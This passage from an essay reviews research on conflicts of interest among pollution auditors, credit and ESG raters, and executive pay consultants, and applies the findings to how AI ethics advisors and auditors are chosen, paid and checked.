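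A blogger, gulzar05 (2015), called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline and doubted that anyone needed a long, expensive trial to show that independent auditors do better than ones the factory chooses. The blogger added that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings, which seems to conflict with the researchers' remark that they knew of no market where the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly. The criticism is fair about the size of the effect, because a reform has more room to improve nearly worthless audits than the better audits of large accounting firms that fear lawsuits.

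In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted fixed fees and random assignment, which software now carries out, but it did not adopt back-checks. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the body that helped to fund the trial, officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves and had not sent anyone back to the plants to measure again. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 audit by CAG, India's national audit office, covers the scheme's reports on 26 industrial units. It found that the air readings did not match those from the regulator's own inspections and that the public could not see the reports. The mismatch doesn't prove that the auditors were lying, because readings taken on different days can differ for innocent reasons. Without back-checks, though, nobody can tell whether the 2015 reform kept the auditors honest.

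India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment and bar auditors from reviewing their own firm's earlier work, but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) pointed out that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid.

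### Bias that the advisor doesn't notice

An auditor who invents a smoke reading knows it is false, but an ethics advisor deciding whether a risk is "acceptable" could lean towards the client and sincerely believe the judgement is fair. Psychologists have tried to find out how often professionals are biased in this way.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of America's four biggest accounting firms five invented cases for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were judging, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in it. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

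The gap is modest, and nothing was at stake in the cases. The auditors had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Both facts probably put them on their guard, yet a single line about who had hired them still changed their answers, which is more striking than the size of the gap.

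Their second experiment tested whether people could drop the bias if paid to. The 112 participants, mostly young adults who had answered advertisements, worked in groups of four made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same file on a fictional company. The agents advised their clients on its value, and the clients then negotiated the price. Each agent also gave the experimenters a valuation that the client would never see, and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of professors. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

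The agents had some idea that their role had swayed them, but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but their valuations were on average $4.2 million below the panel's. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the panel's, and only 25% were right.

The payment method made no measurable difference to the agents' private valuations. Agents on a flat fee were biased too, even though they gained nothing from the sale price. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of payment. Still, Moore and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that working for someone can bias a person's judgment even when their pay doesn't depend on the answer. If so, paying an ethics advisor the same fee whatever they find removes one source of bias but not the bias that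 comes from working for the client.

Paying for accuracy seems to have worked in Gujarat but not in Pittsburgh, probably because the Gujarat auditors could get the right answer by sending a sample to a laboratory. The bonus rewarded them for doing something they already knew how to do. The agents in the Pittsburgh experiment had no such test, so a bonus could only encourage them to be impartial, and they already believed they nearly were. The stakes also differed, and the $3 bonus in Pittsburgh was a weak test of financial incentives. The Pittsburgh agents had also just helped one side bargain, which makes them more like a consultant who helps build a company's AI governance and then assesses it than like an auditor with no earlier involvement.

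The economists Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen looked for self-deception more directly in *Bribing the Self* (2020). In their experiments, an advisor recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisors learned about the commission before evaluating the investments, and others only afterwards. Both groups could earn the same commission, so advisors who cared only about money would have recommended the paid option either way. But those who knew about the commission first recommended it more often. They seem to have convinced themselves that it was better, which is harder to do after forming an opinion.

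In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the work, Saccardo suggests telling advisors about a commission later and leaving them less room for flexible judgment. The first idea is hard to apply to ethics advisors, who always know who the client is. The second is easier, because an advisor can write down the tests and pass marks before seeing any results, which leaves less freedom to dismiss a bad result afterwards.

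If most slanting is sincere, threats will deter less of it than the economic formula implies, because people don't fear punishment for a lie they don't think they are telling. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual process "moral seduction" and apply it to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The idea doesn't explain all slanting, though. The Gujarat auditors who wrote down 140 without switching on the equipment knew they were making up the reading.

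### When disclosing the conflict makes things worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let people judge for themselves. Disclosure costs almost nothing, and legislators have relied on it for pay consultants, among others, but it did badly in its best-known test.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. An advisor who had examined the jar up close suggested a figure. Some advisors earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisors paid for high guesses suggested about $20 on average when guessers weren't told about the conflict, and about $24 when they were. Guessers who knew about the conflict marked the advice down, but by less than the advisors had raised it, so they earned less than guessers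 who hadn't been told.

The advisors may have felt free to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned. They may also have raised their figures to offset the discount they expected the guessers to apply. Even after disclosure, the guessers knew only the direction of the bias, not its size.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on clients who meet their advisor in person. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which advisors had a personal interest in the client's choice. Clients who were told about this interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would now have meant denying the advisor a benefit that both of them knew about. The pressure eased if the disclosure came from a third party, if the advisor didn't know that the client knew, or if the client could decide in private or change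 their mind later.

Other experiments have found disclosure useful. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) let advisors choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisors who would have to disclose it tended to turn it down, and then gave better advice. Church and Kuang (2009) let investors punish an advisor at a cost to themselves, and found that disclosure then reduced the advisor's bias. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could also remind advisors of a professional duty to put the client first. It improved advice in a medical setting, where that duty is strong, but not in a business setting.

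These results fit together fairly well. Disclosure tends to backfire when the advisor cannot avoid the conflict and the person being advised can neither measure the bias nor do anything about it. It helps when the advisor can still avoid the conflict, or when someone can penalise the advisor for slanted advice. Cain's doctoral dissertation also examines which organisational settings ease or worsen the problems with disclosure. The experiments mostly used small sums and strangers who met once, so they are better evidence of which conditions matter than of how large the effects would be in a long commercial relationship.

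An employer reading a vendor's bias audit is in much the same position as the guesser with the coin jar. The employer may learn from the report who paid for it, but can't tell whether to discount its findings a little or a lot, and usually has no way to punish the auditor. The social pressure in the 2013 experiments matters less here, because the employer never meets the advisor. It could matter a good deal to the client's own manager, who may be meeting with a consultant who has just admitted that the firm also sells the recommended fix. A disclosure rule might help most before the contract is signed, if an advisor decides not to sell that fix so as to have nothing to disclose.

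### Checking a judgment that has no agreed answer

Several proposals for AI audits would change who picks and pays the auditor, much as Gujarat did. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or accreditation body select the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to AI models to a group of auditors whom the developer did not select. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the sector move, before it grows much larger, towards payment that doesn't make auditors directly dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat trial supports these ideas as part of a package, but it doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough on its own.

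Back-checks are the harder part to copy. In Gujarat the auditor and the back-checker used the same equipment and procedure, and the law set a numerical limit. Some AI findings can be checked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a hiring tool selects Black applicants at 86% of the rate for white applicants, a second firm with the same data can recalculate the figure. This would catch an invented or careless figure, but it would miss a problem in one job that the vendor had hidden by pooling several jobs, unless the second firm was free to split the data differently.

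Other questions have no agreed measurement. Two careful examiners could honestly disagree about whether a companion chatbot exploits lonely users, so a back-check would show only how often examiners agree. Linking pay to the back-check, as in Gujarat, would reward advisors for guessing what the next examiner will think and discourage them from reporting anything unusual they had noticed.

Small samples would also make it hard to judge AI ethics advisors by back-checks. An audit team in Gujarat that visited 15 plants three times a year and took about seven readings per visit produced about 315 readings, so a one-fifth sample gave 63 checks. An AI ethics advisor with 15 clients a year might issue 15 verdicts, and a fifth of those is three. Suppose, borrowing the Gujarat rates, that a lenient advisor wrongly clears a system 29% of the time and a careful one 5% of the time. Over three back-checks,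 the lenient advisor has a 36% chance of showing no errors, and the careful one has a 14% chance of showing at least one. A regulator would need several years of cases, or would have to check individual test results instead of whole verdicts, before it could fairly disqualify an advisor.

Researchers can get around the lack of a known correct answer by planting a fault themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. With AI, a regulator could build a system with a known fault, such as a hiring model that marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and send it to several advisors as if it were an ordinary job. This would test whether they can find the fault and whether they will report it. It would be less informative about faults that nobody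 has thought to plant.

The experiment on accountants suggests another way to measure bias. Its five cases had no right answer either, but the researchers could still measure bias because they gave the same file to people who believed they were working for different sides. A regulator or professional body could give one AI system's documents and test results to a few dozen ethics advisors, tell half of them that the developer had hired them and half that an insurer had, and compare the verdicts without having to settle which was correct. The difference between the two groups would show how far the advisors lean towards the developer, though an exercise without real fees would probably understate the bias in a paid engagement.

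## Credit and ESG raters: disagreement and favour to paying clients

Credit raters grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In the early 1970s, two firms, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the business in the United States. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, while S&P kept charging the investors who read its ratings until 1974. For those four years, the two firms graded the same bonds but were paid by different parties, which was close to a natural experiment on whether ratings depend on who pays for them.

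### Credit raters before and after the payer changed

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's bond ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it charged investors, but rose after it began charging issuers, until the two firms' ratings no longer differed. The increase occurred only among bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer. A general change in S&P's standards would have raised its ratings of other bonds too.

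The comparison can't show which firm was right, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a study of both firms' switches, starts from the idea that an issuer can give a rater it hires information the public lacks. In its data, more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid raters predicted higher profits later, so some of the optimism was justified. Issuer-paid raters could be both better informed and inclined to favour their clients. Similarly, an advisor hired by an AI vendor may see training data that no outsider can, but it also risks losing future fees if it displeases the vendor.

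Adding a rival that issuers also pay seems to have made ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch, the third large rater, grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, matched the yields investors demanded less closely and predicted default less well. Bolton and colleagues' model allows for this. But the industries where Fitch grew may have differed in other ways that also affected ratings, a problem central to the re-examination by Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that ratings got worse while Fitch grew than that Fitch caused the decline.

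Competition from the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which sells its ratings to investors, had the opposite effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and its upgrades and downgrades carried more information. This is probably because investors now had a second rating that the issuer hadn't paid for, which made a flattering one easier to spot. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and may have picked those about to attract more scrutiny anyway.

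Investor-paid ratings aren't clearly better than issuer-paid ones. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared three issuer-paid raters, one at a time, with the investor-paid Egan-Jones and found that neither payment model consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. If Xia is right that Egan-Jones's presence improved S&P's ratings, this comparison understates the value of having an investor-paid rater in the market.

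Investors also have a stake in ratings, since those who hold a bond gain from a high rating and those who have bet against it gain from a low one. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones, received information at least three times about which way a client had bet. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Fazeli argues that regulated investors benefit from generous ratings because they want the extra income from riskier bonds and can hold less capital against bonds with good ratings.

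Charging the people who rely on a finding would improve AI audits only if those people wanted the truth. An employer deciding whether to buy a hiring tool probably does. An employer that has used the tool for three years, and could face claims from applicants it rejected, may prefer a favourable finding, much as an investor who already holds a bond may prefer a high rating.

### What ESG ratings are and who pays for them

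ESG ratings score a company's environmental, social and governance record, such as its emissions, treatment of workers and board make-up. They began in the 1980s as a service for a small group of investors, including religious bodies, that wanted to avoid certain companies. They have since become a basis for most sustainable investing, and large financial data firms have bought many of the early raters.

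ESG ratings resemble judgments about AI ethics more closely than credit ratings do. A credit rating can be checked against the bond's market price as it trades and against whether the bond defaults, but there is no comparable check on an ESG score. ESG raters also have to decide what good conduct means, and reasonable people disagree about that.

Investors pay for most ESG ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, conclude that ratings shopping does not apply to ESG raters, because the rated companies are not the customers. But rated companies can still pay raters for other services. When S&P bought RobecoSAM's ESG ratings business, one unit ran the survey behind the ratings and another produced in-depth reports for companies that wanted to compare themselves with their peers, according to S&P Global (2020). Vigeo Eiris rated companies for investors while also advising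 companies on how to build ESG principles into their operations, according to IR Impact's *Vigeo and EIRIS merge to form new ESG rating company* (2016).

### How far six raters disagree, and why

Berg and colleagues compared 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies from six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Vigeo Eiris (later Moody's ESG), RobecoSAM (later part of S&P Global), Refinitiv and MSCI. They measured agreement between each pair of raters by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores move together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, against about 0.99 for credit ratings. Agreement was weakest on governance, with an average of 0.30. A company in the top tenth of Sustainalytics scores could be below average for another rater.

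Explaining the gap was harder, because the raters break ESG performance into different parts. Refinitiv used 282 indicators and Moody's ESG used 38. Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators from the six raters into 64 categories, such as water, supply chain and lobbying. For each company, they averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get one score. They then estimated the weight each rater gave each category by finding the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. The weighted sums accounted for between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the rater. With all six ratings in the same form, the researchers could work out how much of the disagreement came from each kind of difference.

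| Source of disagreement | What differs between raters | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How they measure the same thing | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of labour court cases | 56% |
| Scope | Which things they count at all | One includes lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | How much each thing matters to the total | One gives labour practices more weight than lobbying, another less | 6% |

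Raters' measurements differed even on matters of public record. The correlation between their scores was only 0.59 on whether the same person chairs the board and runs the company. On lobbying, companies that scored higher with Sustainalytics tended to score lower with Moody's ESG.

The split depends partly on judgment, because the researchers decided which indicators belonged together. They also treated missing data as a sign of poor performance when estimating the weights. To test the sorting, they repeated the analysis with 26 categories drawn up by the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board and got consistent results. Using 2017 data without KLD also gave very similar results.

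If AI ethics advice develops in the same way, a shared list of risks won't make advisors agree. Two advisors could both examine a hiring tool for racial bias, one by comparing how often it recommends people from each group and the other by comparing how often it rejects people from each group who would have done the job well. They could reach opposite verdicts even though they covered the same subject and gave it the same weight.

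Berg and colleagues also found that a rater's overall view of a company influenced its separate scores. A company that did well with a rater in one category was more likely to do well with that rater in the others. This "rater effect", which psychologists call the halo effect, explained 15% of the variation in category scores after allowing for which company and which category was being scored. Berg and colleagues suggest that it may come from how the agencies organise their work. For example, an analyst who scores one company on every category could form an early impression that affects all the scores. A wish to please the company would produce the same pattern, so the rater effect doesn't show whether the cause is habit or self-interest. If one team gives a client good marks on privacy, fairness and security, its overall impression of the client may have influenced all three, so together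 they may be weaker evidence than three independent marks.

### Honest disagreement and the opening it gives

Raters can disagree this much without favouring anyone. Suppose that companies' true ESG quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that six honest raters each measure it with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The correlation between any two raters is then the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores, which is 10² ÷ (10² + 9.2²), or about 0.54. This matches the average correlation between the real raters.

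An investor can reduce honest error by averaging. The mean of the six scores has a typical error of only 3.8 points, because random mistakes partly cancel. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that real ESG scores contain useful information despite the noise, especially about how ESG relates to stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because that would fix an imperfect measure in place, make the ratings easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research into better measures.

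A company can advertise only its highest score. On average, the highest of the six scores in this example is 11.7 points too high. An average company could therefore quote a score of nearly 62, which only about one company in eight truly reaches. If the raters agreed as closely as credit raters do, with a correlation of 0.99, the typical error would be about 1 point and the highest score would be only about 1.3 points too high. Skreta and Veldkamp described this selection effect for complex assets. Berg and colleagues are right that a company can't stop an ESG rater from publishing a bad score for its investors, but the company can still choose which score to print on the cover of its annual report.

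Low agreement between raters doesn't show capture, and neither does an unusually favourable score from one rater. The evidence has to link favourable scores to payment. Suppose that 400 of the rated companies buy other services from one rater and 400 don't, and that for each company a researcher subtracts the average of the other five raters' scores from this rater's score. If the rater made only honest errors, the average gap for clients and the average gap for non-clients would typically differ by about 0.7 of a point. A difference of 3 points would be very hard to attribute to chance.

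The gap might still have an innocent cause. Clients may be larger companies that publish more about themselves, and this rater may give more credit for that than others do. A researcher would want to see whether the gap opened only after the companies became clients and whether it was wider for those that paid more. The most telling check is whether clients later have fewer scandals or lower emissions than other raters' scores would suggest, as they should if they earned their higher scores.

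### Companies that already paid the rater's parent

Two takeovers let researchers compare ESG ratings before and after a change of ownership. In April 2019 Moody's announced that it was buying a majority stake in Vigeo Eiris, and later that year S&P agreed to buy RobecoSAM's ESG ratings business. Companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings thus became important customers of the ESG rater's new owner, without having bought anything from the ESG rater itself.

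Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, examined more than 25,000 ratings from before and after the takeovers. They measured how far each company's score from the acquired rater was above or below the consensus of three raters not acquired in these deals (Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics). They then compared how this gap changed for credit-rating clients and for other companies, which removes any shift that affected both groups equally.

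*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, a summary published by the investment firm Mirova, reports that clients' scores rose by 0.134 relative to non-clients' scores after the takeovers, about 17% of a standard deviation of the relative rating. A shift of that size would lift a company from the middle of the range to roughly the 57th percentile. It wouldn't move a low-rated company to the top, but it could matter to one close to a fund's cut-off score.

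Other details of the results make favouritism more plausible. The scores of clients and non-clients had moved similarly before the takeovers, and the gap appeared between 2019 and 2021. The rise was 0.214 for the third of clients with the closest credit-rating relationships and 0.108 for the third with the loosest. It was smaller for companies that disclosed more about their ESG record or had more long-term institutional shareholders, perhaps because outsiders could more easily notice an undeserved score.

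Clients whose ESG scores rose more went on to issue more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and Li and colleagues found that they paid less to borrow this way. The rating agencies also benefited, because companies with higher ESG scores were more likely to have whichever of Moody's or S&P owned the ESG rater rate their new bonds. A rater paid by investors can therefore still have a reason to please the companies it rates if its parent sells them other services.

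Li and colleagues considered whether credit analysts' private knowledge of their clients might have justified the better ESG scores. If it had, the scores should have become better at predicting later outcomes. Instead they became worse at it, as the link between clients' scores and later ESG news weakened and higher scores predicted higher greenhouse gas emissions.

That result is the study's best evidence, but it could have other causes. The acquired raters may have changed their methods under new ownership in ways that suited big bond issuers, such as by giving more credit for published policies. Issuers with closer credit-rating relationships would then get larger increases even if nobody intended to please a client. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of what happened inside the agencies, can't fully exclude other explanations and have no unbiased rating to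 compare against. They also ask whether any bias came from analysts' discretion or from changes to the method itself. This matters to regulators because keeping analysts away from sales staff wouldn't fix a method that favours clients.

### Companies that share an owner with the rater

A rater can have a reason to favour a company that has never paid it or its affiliates. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied "sister firms", companies that share a large shareholder with the rater. Fund managers attract more money when their holdings have good ESG scores, so a manager who also owns part of the rater has a reason to want those scores high.

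The researchers used ratings from KLD, whose big institutional shareholders they could identify from 2010, when the listed company MSCI bought it. KLD gave higher scores to sister firms, which shared a big shareholder with it, than to similar companies, and the advantage grew with the size of the shareholder's stake in the rater. When a change in the rater's ownership turned a company into a sister firm, KLD later upgraded it, while its scores from other agencies stayed the same. If the company had really improved, the other agencies should have upgraded it too.

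A common owner could raise a company's score by pressuring the rater, by pressing the company to behave better (in which case the higher score would be deserved), or by passing information between the two. For example, it could tell the rater about the company's good works, or tell the company what the rater counts. Tang and colleagues found little sign that the owners' activism explained the scores, since shareholder proposals and similar campaigns weren't associated with higher ones. They did find modest evidence that owners passed information, mainly about financially unimportant matters. Mirova's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* adds that the inflation was concentrated in these minor items, while scores on serious concerns were not similarly inflated.

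A rater that wanted to help a company without an obvious lie would raise its scores on trivial items, because nobody loses money over a generous mark there. The evidence also fits a milder explanation, that the company learned which boxes to tick. Either way, the higher scores didn't reflect better conduct. Sister firms that started with high scores had poorer ESG performance afterwards.

The study covers one rater over a fairly short period when the market was young, and Tang and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They argue that the owners' influence and interests fit the results better than the alternatives, but they don't claim to have settled which mechanism was at work.

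A similar study of credit ratings supports this finding. After Moody's listed its shares in 2000, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of it from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds from companies in which these two investors had important holdings. Moody's rated those companies more favourably than S&P did, and the gap was wider where the holding was larger or older. Moody's ratings weren't more informative in a way that would justify the difference.

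These ties are harder to see than a fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a ban on equity stakes for lead auditors, but it wouldn't cover these ties, because the auditors may own nothing. An investment fund with stakes in both an AI developer and the firm that evaluates it would be in the same position as the owners in these studies. Anyone relying on the evaluation would need to know who owns the evaluator as well as who pays it.

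### Europe's rules for ESG raters

The European Union (2024) has put ESG raters under direct supervision through Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since 2 July 2026. Raters must get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets supervisor, which can investigate, fine and suspend them. A proposal for the regulation cited Li and colleagues' study among its evidence.

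The regulation bars an ESG rater from selling consulting, credit ratings or audits. With safeguards, a rater may offer investment services, banking, insurance and benchmarks (the indexes that investment funds follow), though benchmarks also need ESMA's approval. The European Commission requires raters that offer these services to put their analysts in separate structures and workspaces from colleagues in the other business.

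Analysts may not negotiate fees with the companies they rate, trade the securities of rated companies in their area of responsibility, or rate a company they worked for in the past year. After rating a company, they must wait nine months before taking a senior management job there.

The ban on other services applies to the legal entity, so a corporate group may still own an ESG rater and a credit rater as separate companies. Vigeo Eiris was already a separate subsidiary of Moody's when its scores for Moody's clients appear to have risen, so this rule alone wouldn't have prevented the arrangement that Li and colleagues studied. The regulation also bars analysts who assess a company for an ESG rating from working on credit ratings, and it requires raters to manage conflicts that come from the wider group or from shareholders. If those measures fail, ESMA can order a rater to end the activity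 or relationship that causes the conflict, or to stop issuing ESG ratings. How much the regulation achieves will depend on whether ESMA uses that power against large groups.

ESMA has started to draw the line between forbidden and permitted consulting. Its *Consulting activities to investors or undertakings* (2026) explains that a rater may not help clients improve their ESG rating by advising on sustainability disclosures, targets or strategy, but that tax and accounting advice is distant enough from ESG ratings not to require a separate company. This would catch the most blatant form of cross-selling, in which a rater sells advice on how to do well in its own ratings, but it takes less account of fees from other services. Credit ratings also have little to do with ESG conduct, yet Li and colleagues' results suggest that the fees for them mattered. A large tax contract could have the same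 effect, though the regulation has a general clause requiring raters to refuse any other service that creates a risk of conflict of interest.

Raters must publish their methods, models and main assumptions. They must give separate environmental, social and governance scores, or disclose the weights behind a combined one. The list of required public disclosures, as reproduced by Lexaris, includes general information on how the rater sets its fees and how its business is funded, the main risks of conflicts of interest and the steps taken to reduce them. A reader could learn that a rater's parent sells credit ratings, but not necessarily which companies buy them or how much they spend, so the reader would know that the score might be biased but not by how much.

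Publishing the weights would also do little about disagreement, since Berg and colleagues traced only 6% of it to weights. They recommend getting companies to report ESG data in a common form and agreeing on a shared set of categories, so that raters start from the same facts. The regulation forbids ESMA and governments to interfere with raters' methods or scores, because European lawmakers wanted to preserve a range of approaches. A regulator that could overrule scores might also put pressure on raters itself. As a result, ESMA can check whether a rater followed its own rules but can't tell it that a company deserved a lower score.

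For five years, raters must keep records detailed enough for someone to reconstruct each rating. These records could allow something like Gujarat's back-checks, at least for errors in applying a published method. Raters must also notify a company at least two working days before issuing its first rating, so that it can point out factual mistakes. The notice should prevent some errors, but it also gives companies a set opportunity to argue, which the investors who rely on the rating don't have.

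It is too early to measure any effect. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* gives 2 November 2026 as the deadline for existing medium and large raters to apply for authorisation, and small ones can spend three years under lighter rules. ESMA has confirmed that existing raters that notified it in time and then applied may keep operating until it decides on their applications. Once authorised raters have produced a few years of scores, researchers could repeat Li and colleagues' comparison to see whether clients of the raters' parent companies still get higher scores.

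## Advisors to boards and shareholders: pay consultants and proxy advisors

Large American companies usually hire a consultant to advise the board on the chief executive's pay. The consultant knows the law and holds confidential data on what other companies pay. The same firm may also run the company's pension plan or advise on middle managers' salaries. The board's pay committee chooses the pay consultant, but the chief executive ultimately controls the other contracts, which can be worth more than ten times as much. A consultant who recommends a modest package may therefore annoy the person who controls the larger contracts. An AI ethics advisor would face the same conflict of interest if a board's risk committee hired it to judge a product while the product's head was buying software work from the same firm.

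### Whether consultants who sell more recommend more pay

In 2007 a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained confidential fee data from six consulting firms. Its report, *Conflicts of Interest Among Executive Compensation Consultants*, found that over two-thirds of the Fortune 250 companies whose consultants had conflicts hadn't told shareholders. In 30 cases the company had called its consultant "independent" while paying it for other services. The median chief executive's salary was 67% higher at companies with the most conflicted consultants than at companies that didn't use conflicted consultants.

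The committee did not allow for the size of the companies. Very large companies pay their chief executives more and also buy more pension work, so the two would rise together even if every consultant were honest. Cadman, Carter and Hillegeist (2010), in *The Incentives of Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*, did allow for such differences among 755 companies that used a consultant in 2006. They had no fee data, so they used three signs of a possible conflict: the company said that its consultant sold it other services, the consultant was not one of two large firms that sold only pay advice, or the company bought a lot of non-audit work from its auditor, which suggested a relaxed attitude to conflicts in general. None of these signs was consistently associated with higher pay, or with pay that depended less on performance.

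Murphy and Sandino (2010), in *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants*, found the opposite in the same journal that year. In both the United States and Canada, pay was higher where the consultant provided other services. In Canada, it was also higher where the fees for those services were large relative to the fee for pay advice. The Canadian fee result is more persuasive, because fees show how much the consultant stood to lose, while a yes-or-no disclosure doesn't distinguish a trivial contract from an enormous one. However, according to Cadman and colleagues, an earlier draft by Murphy and Sandino used cruder signs of conflict and found no effect. If the effect depends on the measure, it is probably modest or confined to some companies.

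Murphy and Sandino also expected consultants who worked for the board to recommend lower pay than those who worked for management, but in the American data, pay was higher when the consultant worked for the board.

Weak boards complicate all these comparisons. Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker's *Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels* (2012) studied 2,110 companies and found that those with weaker governance paid CEOs more and used consultants more often. When it compared companies with similar governance, the pay gap between users and non-users of consultants was no longer statistically significant. It also found no sign that cross-selling raised pay. Murphy and Sandino's *Compensation Consultants and the Level, Composition, and Complexity of CEO Pay* (2020) still found a gap after similar matching, and attributed it mostly to the more complicated pay plans that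 consultants design and partly to conflicts of interest.

### What happened when companies had to disclose the fees

Carter had sent her team's study to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, in September 2009, and warned that making companies disclose consultants' fees might do little good because the problem "may not be as severe as has been alleged". The SEC went ahead, and from February 2010 a company that bought more than $120,000 of other services from its pay consultant had to publish the fees for both those services and the pay advice. A company that bought only pay advice from its consultant didn't have to publish any fees.

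Large consulting firms such as Hewitt, Mercer and Towers Watson reacted within months by spinning off specialist businesses that sold only pay advice and were run by former senior partners, according to Chu, Faasse and Rau's *New Evidence on Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*. Specialists' share of the market rose from 47% to 62% in 2010 and to 79% by 2012.

Companies that moved to specialists paid their chief executives 9.7% more in median total compensation than similar companies that stayed with multi-service firms, which suggests that cross-selling was not the whole problem. In the published version of the research, *Do compensation consultants enable higher CEO pay?* (2018), Chu and colleagues concluded that the disclosure rule had sorted companies into two groups. Companies that used their consultants honestly could publish the fees with little embarrassment, while those that wanted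 cover for generous pay had a reason to switch to a consultant with nothing to disclose.

The 9.7% doesn't show that specialists caused the higher pay, because companies chose whether to switch, and those already planning a raise may have been keener to do so. Either way, shareholders who took the move to an "independent" specialist as a sign of restraint were, on average, misled. Advisors in the laboratory who turned down a conflict so they would have nothing to disclose then gave better advice, but companies setting pay could get rid of the disclosure and keep the generous recommendation.

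Specialists still need the client to hire them again. *Executive Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay* (Conyon, 2011) treats repeat business and cross-selling as separate threats to a consultant's independence, and the fee rule dealt only with cross-selling. Chu and colleagues found that consultants were less likely to lose a client to a competitor after the chief executive's pay had risen. This is direct evidence that q in the trade-off formula, the extra chance of losing the client after an unwelcome finding, is above zero.

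Boards can also shop for a consultant who will give a generous opinion on pay. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* (Goh and Gupta, 2010) found that executives at companies in Britain's FTSE 350 between 2002 and 2008 got larger salary rises in the year their company changed its main consultant. The timing alone doesn't prove that boards went looking for a generous opinion, because a company that had just decided to pay more might also want new advice on how to do it.

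Whether management has its own pay consultant may matter more than what the board's consultant sells. Chu and colleagues found that median pay was 12.9% lower where only the board had a consultant than at similar companies where management had hired one as well. This doesn't contradict Murphy and Sandino's surprising result, because they compared consultants who worked for the board with consultants who worked for management. But a board that lets executives bring their own consultant to the negotiation may already be weak, which could explain part of the 12.9% difference.

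### How a consultant can raise pay without recommending a figure

Boards usually set pay by looking at a peer group of comparable companies and aiming near the middle. In a group of seven whose chief executives earn $6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 million, the middle figure is $9 million. If the consultant swaps the two lowest-paying companies for two that pay $11 million and $13 million, the middle figure rises to $11 million. Every number in the report is accurate, and the board believes it is paying the going rate.

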